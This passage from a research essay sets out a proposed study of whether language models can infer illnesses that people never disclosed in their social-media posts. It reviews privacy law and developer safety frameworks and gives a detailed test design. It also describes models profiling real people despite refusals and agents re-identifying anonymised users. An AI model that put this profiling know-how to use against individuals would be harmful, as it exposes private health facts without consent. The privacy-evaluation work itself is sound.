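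Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, avoided the second problem by using people's own conversations. They had a model draw inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who rated 215 of the inferences. The participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

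People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. Average comfort was 1.7 for these inferences, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant didn't dispute the system's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that her conversations had revealed it. An inference about an illness that someone has deliberately not mentioned would probably be both intrusive and surprising.

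Participants were uncomfortable with wrong inferences more often than with right ones. They rated 166 inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of them, or 9 percent. They rated about 34 as inaccurate, based on the published percentages, and were uncomfortable with 22 of those, or roughly two thirds. This supports counting false diagnoses as a harm in themselves, as well as a sign of poor model performance.

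Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.8 for the company providing the chatbot, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that would act on it. The information was the same in each case, so the differences fit contextual integrity well. Participants often reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and got something in return. When a stranger feeds someone's public posts into a model, that person has made no such choice and gets nothing in return, so the high average comfort probably doesn't apply to them. The study also had only 18 participants, most of whom used language models daily.

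Seeing such inferences may change what people post. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson (2026) had more than 250 people use a simulated social network, then offered them a profile that a language model had written from their activity. Most said they expected to think more carefully about what they revealed online, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

### Inferred health data in law

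European law treats some inferences about health as health data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organizations from processing health data and certain other sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that in 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that this protection extends to data that could reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule under which an ethics commission published declarations that included the names of people's partners. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the court reasoned that readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

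Two years later, the CJEU applied the same idea to health in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), which concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The court held that customers' names, addresses and order details were health data, even when the medicine needed no prescription, because they linked a person to a medicine and its uses. This applied even though a customer might be buying for somebody else.

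By this reasoning, a company that ran a model over our student's posts and recorded "probably had influenza" would be processing health data, very likely even if the guess was wrong. It is less clear whether the posts themselves would count as health data before anyone drew a conclusion from them. A change in posting rate, for example, is much more weakly linked to illness than buying a medicine is, and neither ruling sets a minimum strength for the link.

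The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves. A company would have trouble relying on it here, since the student published posts about a television series, not the fact that she had flu. The regulation also doesn't cover purely personal activity, so it might not apply to a former partner who pasted her posts into a chatbot at home.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) describes its exemption for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training. The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. According to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026), they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and allow sensitive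 data in AI training with new safeguards. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position, and *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyzed more than 1,000 proposed amendments. In late November, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (LDH, 2026) was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights. The exemption concerns how companies build models, so it would not by itself allow an employer to use one to infer an applicant's illness.

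Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is more explicit about inference, because it defines consumer health data to include health information that a company derives from other data, such as by machine learning. But the act does not treat publicly available information as personal information, so it is debatable how far it protects someone whose illness a company inferred from public posts.

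These laws mainly restrict organizations that can be identified and sued. They do much less to stop someone from using a chatbot to target one person, so the model's behavior matters more in that case.

### What developers test now

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they look for and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest 34 percent. The frameworks tended to focus on fixed categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

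Inferring an undisclosed illness fits badly into such a framework, because these frameworks deal with catastrophes, and this practice would harm people one at a time, often without their knowledge.

Two laws have made the frameworks more important but haven't changed their focus much. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to have a framework. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of the kinds just mentioned, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. This could include privacy, but the code doesn't require a test of health inference. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A developer whose framework never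 mentions health inference could ignore it without violating the framework.

Outside these frameworks, Hussain found that ChatGPT often gave substantive help with surveillance tasks requested in plain language. Hussain also reports that widely used tests of harmful behavior don't treat surveillance as a separate subject, though one test includes it among seven topics.

AutoProfiler got GPT-4 and GPT-5 to profile hundreds of real people, so refusals evidently didn't prevent it. But a model that agrees to name an illness may still name the wrong one, and no developer or government evaluator appears to have published a test of how often models are right about illnesses that people never mentioned.

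### Reasons not to test

There may be nothing to find, as the 2020 study suggests. If a test only confirmed this, researchers would have collected a lot of private data for little benefit.

A signal that is useless for scanning strangers can still matter to someone who is already suspicious, though. A flag from the 2014 posting-rate method raises a stranger's chance of flu only from 1 percent to about 3 percent. For an employee whose manager already thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she was ill, the same calculation gives

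$$\frac{0.359 \times 0.30}{0.359 \times 0.30 + 0.123 \times 0.70} \approx 0.56$$

or 56 percent. A finding of no signal would be useful too. Developers could train models to say that they can't tell, and people could discount anyone who offered to sell such diagnoses.

A test might also help people misuse models by showing which prompts and signals work best. This risk is limited, because the 2014 paper already described its signals and Staab and colleagues showed that attribute inference requires little prompting. Researchers could publish accuracy scores and withhold the most effective prompts. They would also need to avoid exaggerating their results, because a figure of 99 percent accuracy in a headline could frighten people out of posting about harmless things, even if it later turned out to be wrong.

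The need for sensitive data is a harder problem. Volunteers can agree to share their own records, as the Pennsylvania patients did, but they can't consent for their friends. The 2014 researchers collected tweets from 913,082 contacts and almost certainly didn't ask each of them for permission. A test of the network signal would repeat that intrusion on some scale. A test limited to volunteers' own words and posting times would avoid most of it, but would leave out a signal that a real observer could use.

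Language models are worth testing even though purpose-built classifiers have existed for over a decade. Building a classifier requires data from patients with known diagnoses, which a jealous former partner doesn't have, whereas anyone can use a chatbot. The older programs are still useful for comparison, because if a simple count of posts did as well as the best language model, making models refuse would protect very few people.

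Finally, developers have limited time for safety testing, and it is reasonable for them to put weapons and cyberattacks first. This is a good reason not to require the test before every release, at least while nobody knows whether models have this ability. Developers' limited time matters less for one careful study with volunteers, because outside researchers could run it, and the results would tell developers whether they need to do more.

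## How a sound test would be built

A study of fitness trackers already has most of the parts a sound test would need. In *Homekit2020* (Merrill, Safranchik and colleagues, 2023), 5,034 consenting American adults wore Fitbits for about four months, starting in the winter of 2019–20. A daily survey asked about symptoms, and participants who reported flu-like symptoms swabbed their own noses and sent the sample to a laboratory, which confirmed influenza in 206 people.

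Merrill and colleagues tested how well nine models could predict a positive swab from the previous seven days of heart rate, steps and sleep. The best AUC was 0.88. But of the 0.05 percent of cases that the same type of model scored as most likely to be positive, only 3.9 percent were. That is about 100 times the base rate, but it still means about 25 false alarms for every correct one. They suggest that such models may be no better than asking people about their symptoms. Farooq (2023) concluded that algorithms using wearable sensors weren't accurate enough to detect influenza.

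A social-media test could follow the same plan, with posts in place of heart rates:

1. Recruit adults who post publicly, and get their consent to use both their posts and their health data.
2. Ask them about symptoms every week through one flu season. Anyone who falls ill reports the date and sends in a swab.
3. Label each person-week as influenza, another illness or well.
4. Identify and remove posts that state the illness, using a rule written in advance.
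5. Choose prompts and thresholds on one group of people, and test on another.
6. Give each model the same cases with four kinds of input, and compare its scores with simple baselines.
7. Measure separately how often each model refuses.

### Swabs and dates

Flu Watch, an English study, shows that people will keep to such a schedule. *Cohort Profile* (Fragaszy, Warren-Gash and colleagues, 2016) reports that the study contacted households every week during six periods of flu between 2006 and 2011, and asked anyone with a respiratory illness to take a nasal swab on the second day of illness. Households responded in 87 percent of weeks. According to *Symptom profiles of community cases infected by influenza, RSV, rhinovirus, seasonal coronavirus*, the study followed 5,484 people for 118,158 person-weeks, an average of about 22 weeks each.

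Flu Watch also tested many swabs for other viruses, such as the rhinoviruses that cause colds. A social-media test should do the same, because a model that flags people with colds as often as people with influenza is detecting that they feel unwell rather than that they have flu.

Swabbing only people who feel ill misses infections without symptoms, which make up 25 to 75 percent of influenza infections according to estimates cited by Fragaszy and colleagues. Flu Watch looked for these infections by comparing blood samples from before and after the season, but a rise in antibodies doesn't show which week the person was infected. Missing these infections matters little for this test, because someone without symptoms has no illness to keep quiet about. If 400 of them went unnoticed in 100,000 person-weeks, only 0.4 percent of those weeks would be mislabeled.

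Participants may post differently when they get flu if they know researchers will search their posts for signs of it. Researchers could avoid this by asking people who have just finished a flu study to donate posts they have already made. Some would decline, probably most often those with something to hide.

### Comparing people within the same week

Suppose half of a season's influenza cases fall in 4 of its 20 weeks. A program that flags everybody in those four weeks and nobody in the rest would have an AUC of 0.65 without reading any posts. To rule this out, researchers should compare each ill participant with well participants from the same region in the same week, so that a program using only the date would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

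A language model needs no training on the participants, but researchers still have to choose a prompt and a threshold. If they try twenty prompts on the test cases and report the best one, they inflate the score. They should make these choices using people who are not in the test, and keep roommates and families in the same group. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026), a study of what public records reveal about people and companies, similarly keeps each person and their household together in either the training or the test data.

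Merrill and colleagues also trained models on the first half of the season and tested them on the second, and the scores were about as high as when they tested on new people. A later season would be a stricter test for posts, since the topics people write about change from year to year.

The test should also separate real-time inference from hindsight. Someone who wants to know today whether our student has flu can use only what she has posted so far. A manager asking in April about her absence in February can also see how quickly she returned to her usual posting rate.

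### Removing posts that state the illness

The most useful participants are those who had influenza and never mentioned it, because their posts need no editing. Researchers still need a rule to identify them, which could count a post as a disclosure if the author says they are or were ill, describes a symptom as their own, or mentions a test or treatment. The rule should also cover other people's posts about the participant, and posts from several weeks after the illness, since people may mention it late. Two readers who don't know the swab results would apply the rule to the posts of both ill and well participants and report how often they disagreed.

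Some posts will be borderline. Under this rule, "day three of toast and daytime TV" is not a disclosure, but a post about a doctor's appointment might be. Researchers could score the models under a strict version of the rule, which excludes borderline posts, and a lenient one, which includes them. If a model does well only under the lenient version, most of its success comes from reading posts that nearly disclose the illness.

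Researchers could get more cases by deleting the disclosures of people who mentioned having flu, but other hints may remain. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, for five of eight conditions, the search for clinical explanations changed more than any other theme over the year before the deleted post.

Deletion can also create clues. Suppose a man posts 30 times in the week he has flu, and 12 of the posts mention it. Deleting those leaves 18, which a model using his posting rate would treat as a real 40 percent drop. Well participants have few posts to delete, so the drop alone reveals that he was ill. Researchers could delete a similar share of posts at random from well participants' weeks, but the gaps left in some conversations would still hint at illness.

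Masking individual words causes a different problem. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. When they masked the names of conditions, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. On posts that had never named a condition, it was 0.79. They consider this second test more informative, because masked posts look unlike anything the models saw in training. *MATCHA* (2026), which uses a Chinese dataset of the same name, likewise attributes most of the loss to masking the disorders' names, and masking further clinical terms changed little. Neither dataset used clinical diagnoses as labels, but the results are a good reason to report scores for people who never named a condition separately from scores for people whose posts researchers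 have edited.

Masking also leaves a great deal for a model to infer. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, judge anonymized text by what a model can still work out about each person in it:

$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\text{facts a model can infer after anonymization}}{\text{facts recorded from the original text}}$$

In a set of court judgments, one program masked 99.7 percent of direct identifiers, such as names, but protected only 33 percent of the facts.

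Anonymization fails if a model can still infer the hidden fact, but the influenza test is meant to measure that ability. If researchers deleted posts until no model could guess the illness, they would delete the signal and wrongly report that none existed. To check the removal, a new reader should look for words that state the illness, without trying to guess who was ill.

### Four kinds of input

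Each model would see the same cases four times, so that any difference in its score comes from the input:

| Input | What the model receives | What it might find for our student |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A fixed number of posts from the week, without dates | A television series and a late assignment |
| Text and timing | Dated posts from that week and the three months before | A drop from 38 posts a week to 10 |
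| Text and contacts' posts | Her text, plus posts by friends who have consented | A roommate who had a fever that week |
| Agent | A fixed archive of all of these, local flu figures and software for calculations | How rare such a quiet week is for her, and whether flu was spreading nearby |

The text-only model has to receive the same number of posts for everyone, say five, because a shorter list would reveal that someone had posted less that week. If someone posted fewer than five times that week, the case counts as "unknown" because the model has too little text to judge.

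Contacts must also consent to the use of their posts. Flu Watch accepted a household only if every member agreed to take part, and a social-media test could similarly recruit groups of roommates or close friends. Such a test would leave out most of a person's followers, so it would probably underestimate what a real observer could learn from them.

An agent is a model that can choose its own steps and use tools. It is the closest of the four to a determined observer, but it shouldn't have open access to the internet during the test, because it might find a post that the researchers had removed or an account on another platform where the student did mention her flu. Limiting the agent to a fixed archive would prevent this, and researchers could log its searches and calculations to see which evidence it used.

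### What the models have to beat

A model can be right about someone without learning anything from their posts. Al Ameen separates the sources of a system's score like this:

$$\text{accuracy} = S \times R + G$$

Here $S$ is the share of questions answerable from the public record, $R$ is the share of those that the system gets right, and $G$ is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck, with no support in the record. In a test on sixteen invented people, guessing the most common answer among the other fifteen was right 52.7 percent of the time. Lucky guesses would be a bigger problem with influenza, because "well" is the right answer for nearly every person-week.

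The test therefore needs several baselines:

- **The calendar and the local flu level.** This baseline gives everyone in a region the same risk each week. CDC's *Facts About Estimated Flu Burden* describes weekly reports that could supply the level, but they count flu-like symptoms among people who see a doctor or nurse. Swabs from participants outside the test group would be a useful addition.
- **Demographics.** In CDC's figures, a median of 9.3 percent of children get sick with flu in a season, compared with 3.9 percent of people aged 65 and over. As with diabetes, a model could exploit such differences just by inferring a person's age.
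- **A simple classifier.** It would use the change in a person's posting rate and a short list of keywords. In the Reddit study by Boulila and colleagues, a basic word-frequency classifier scored 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the three language models that the researchers combined.
- **Human readers.** They would get the same posts and instructions as the models. Nobody could read 100,000 person-weeks, but at two minutes each, a sample of 1,000 would take about 33 hours.

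A model may score no better than these baselines because the posts held no evidence or because it missed the evidence. To distinguish the two, Al Ameen takes a copy of the record, adds documents that plainly state the answer, and checks whether a system finds it. For influenza, researchers could add "in bed with flu" to copies of some accounts. If a model misses even those posts, its low score on people who didn't disclose their illness is weak evidence that their posts held no clues. Several people should write the added posts so that the wording varies. Al Ameen's program recovered 188 of 235 company facts written from fixed templates, but only 38 of 233 worded by another model.

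### An illustrative season

This invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose researchers follow 5,000 people for 20 weeks, or 100,000 person-weeks, and 8 percent of them get influenza, making 400 cases. Eight percent is the CDC's average for the US population, where the share varies from 3 to 11 percent between seasons. Half of the people who get influenza never mention it, close to the 18 of 35 in the 2014 study, so there are 200 silent cases. For simplicity, we assume each illness fills one person-week.

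A model finds half of the silent cases and raises false alarms in 5 percent of the person-weeks without influenza:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent influenza | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| No influenza | 4,980 | 94,620 | 99,600 |
| Total | 5,080 | 94,720 | 99,800 |

The table leaves out the 200 people who disclosed their flu, because researchers would score them separately. Of the 5,080 alarms, 100 are correct, a precision of about 2 percent. False alarms average about one per participant over the season, and if they were spread at random, 64 percent of people who never had flu would get at least one.

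This is a fairly good classifier. If its scores follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.88, the same as the best result with Fitbits. Flagging 5 percent of person-weeks at random would find only about 10 of the 200 silent cases, and rarely more than 16.

With 200 silent cases, the margin of error on recall is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 43 to 57 percent. That alone puts precision between 1.7 and 2.2 percent. Treating the 99,600 person-weeks behind the false-alarm rate as independent would understate its margin of error, because they come from only 5,000 people, and someone with erratic posting habits might set off an alarm every other week. Researchers should instead calculate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole people. It would be about 0.6 points in the worst case, where all of a person's weeks give the same result.

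A real study might have fewer cases. *Homekit2020* had almost the same number of participants, and only 206 of them tested positive. If half of those had not disclosed their illness in their posts, the margin of error on recall would be about 10 percentage points. Researchers might need to combine data from two seasons.

Whether such a result should cause concern depends on who is using the model. For scanning strangers, 2 percent precision is close to useless, and raising it to one half with the same recall would mean cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. For someone like the manager who already thought there was a 30 percent chance that an employee had been ill, the important number is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.50/0.05, or 10. A flag multiplies the odds by that number:

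$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 10 \approx 4.3$$

The manager would become 81 percent sure, provided the suspicion didn't already come from the same posts.

A ratio of 5 or more could reasonably count as a concern, since it turns a 30 percent suspicion into 68 percent. The whole margin of error should lie above 5, and the model should clearly beat the simple classifier on the same silent cases. The invented result meets the first requirement, because even the unfavorable ends of both margins, 43 and 5.6 percent, give a ratio of almost 8. Researchers should also look at each model's most confident answers. A model that found only 20 of the 200 people, with five false alarms, would have a recall of 10 percent, but those 20 people would still have good reason to worry.

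A finding of no signal would also be much more informative than the one from 2020. With 200 silent cases, an AUC of 0.50 would have a margin of error of about ±0.04, compared with roughly ±0.1 in the earlier studies. Such a result would rule out all but a very faint signal in people like the participants, though only for influenza.

### Confidence and the option to answer "unknown"

Models should give a probability for each case as well as a yes or no. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 20 of every 100 people to whom it gives a 20 percent chance of flu have it. A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. One that gave every participant a 0.2 percent chance each week would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish people who had flu from those who didn't.

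Calibration also depends on the base rate. If the human readers' sample of 1,000 contained all 200 silent cases and 800 well weeks, a flag from the model in the example would mean a 71 percent chance of influenza, compared with 2 percent among all participants. Researchers should therefore check calibration at the real base rate and give the model that rate.

Good calibration on one set of posts may not carry over to another. The combination of three models that Boulila and colleagues selected had an average gap of 0.3 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. On a separate collection of Reddit posts, the gap grew to 6.6 points and the models were overconfident.

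The models also need a way to answer "unknown", which is the best answer from our student's text alone. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of what assistants with long-term memory learn about their users, tells its model to answer "undetermined" rather than guess at random when it has no basis for an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes that well-calibrated models could also pass uncertain cases to a person for review.

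The scoring has to discourage both guessing and excessive caution. If "unknown" always counts as an error, a model scores better by always answering "well" than by answering "unknown". If researchers leave "unknown" answers out of the score, a model can answer one easy case, decline the other 99,799 and get perfect precision. Researchers should publish the share of cases each model answered and its precision on those cases, and count an "unknown" for an ill person as a missed case when they calculate recall.

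### Refusals

A refusal means something different from an answer of "unknown", though the two may look alike. Suppose a model refuses to answer for 160 of the 200 silent people and correctly identifies 20 of the other 40. Its recall is 10 percent if refusals count as misses, but 50 percent among the people it answered for. Someone who found a way around the refusals might get the higher rate for all 200.

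Published results sometimes count refusals together with abstentions for lack of evidence. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to identify 33 scientists from interview transcripts and reported 22 "refusals or abstentions" as one number. That number doesn't show how often the agent lacked evidence and how often it declined to look. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second model to sort replies into answers, replies that the question is unanswerable for lack of information, and other abstentions. A health test could use the same three groups.

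To measure capability, evaluators could ask the developer for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or use a prompt that explains the study and the participants' consent. They should test compliance using ordinary requests, such as those a worried roommate, an employer or a former partner might make. Invented profiles are good enough for the compliance test, because it doesn't matter there whether the model's answer is right.

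Evaluators should also check whether a model refuses more often when the person was actually ill. If it declines to discuss people whose posts suggest flu but reports that everyone else seems fine, a refusal reveals the illness.

### Invented profiles, donated posts and outside evaluators

Researchers should test their software and prompts on invented profiles, which put nobody's privacy at risk. But the clues in these profiles are planted, as in SynthPAI, so only real posts can show how much people reveal about illnesses they haven't disclosed.

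Removing names from donated posts doesn't make them anonymous. In another part of their study, Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 Hacker News users and gave summaries to an agent with web access. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25. Each profile cost one to four dollars. These users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. A participant who donates posts and swab results should still assume that anyone who obtains the file could find out who they are.

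Donated posts also contain information about other people. Oh and colleagues tested a method designed to protect one main person in each document. In court judgments, one version of the method protected 47 percent of the facts about the main person but only 36 percent of the facts about everyone mentioned.

Posts and swab results should stay on a secure system. *Homekit2020* lets outside researchers use its data if they verify their identity, submit a short research plan and promise not to try to identify participants. People are easier to identify from posts than from step counts, so posts need stricter control. An independent evaluator could hold the records, run every model on its own system and release only totals. The developer would then never see the posts and couldn't train a later model on the test. The evaluator would need access to the strongest commercial models, which the study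 of teenagers' Instagram messages had to leave out for the same security reasons. To provide that access, a developer might install its model on the evaluator's system or agree to process the posts without storing them.

### Memorized posts and what to publish

A model may have seen a participant's posts during training, including those researchers removed. If our student had tweeted "finally over the flu" and the model had memorized it, deleting the tweet from the test wouldn't help. This is hard to check. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du and colleagues report that existing methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a model's initial training data do no better than random guessing under rigorous conditions. Newer methods that combine evidence from many passages work better.

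The safest solution is to use posts written after the developer finished collecting the model's training data. This conflicts somewhat with asking people to donate old posts, but a study that ends in April could collect the season's posts in May and test models whose training data ends before the season began. Each new generation of models would need posts from a new season.

Before testing, researchers should publish the removal rule, the baselines and the result they would consider a cause for concern. Afterwards, even if the models find nothing, they should publish the full table of correct and incorrect flags for each model and input, with margins of error and separate figures for silent people. They should keep totals for very small groups private, since "one silent case among three participants over 70" could identify somebody.

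The posts and the most effective prompts should also stay private. Lermen and colleagues described their method in general terms and withheld the agent, the exact prompts and the tool settings to prevent misuse. Withholding this material makes a result harder to reproduce, but a second evaluator could repeat the test on the secure system. Researchers who want to show how a model reached a correct diagnosis should invent an example, because a real one would reveal the illness that a participant had chosen not to mention.
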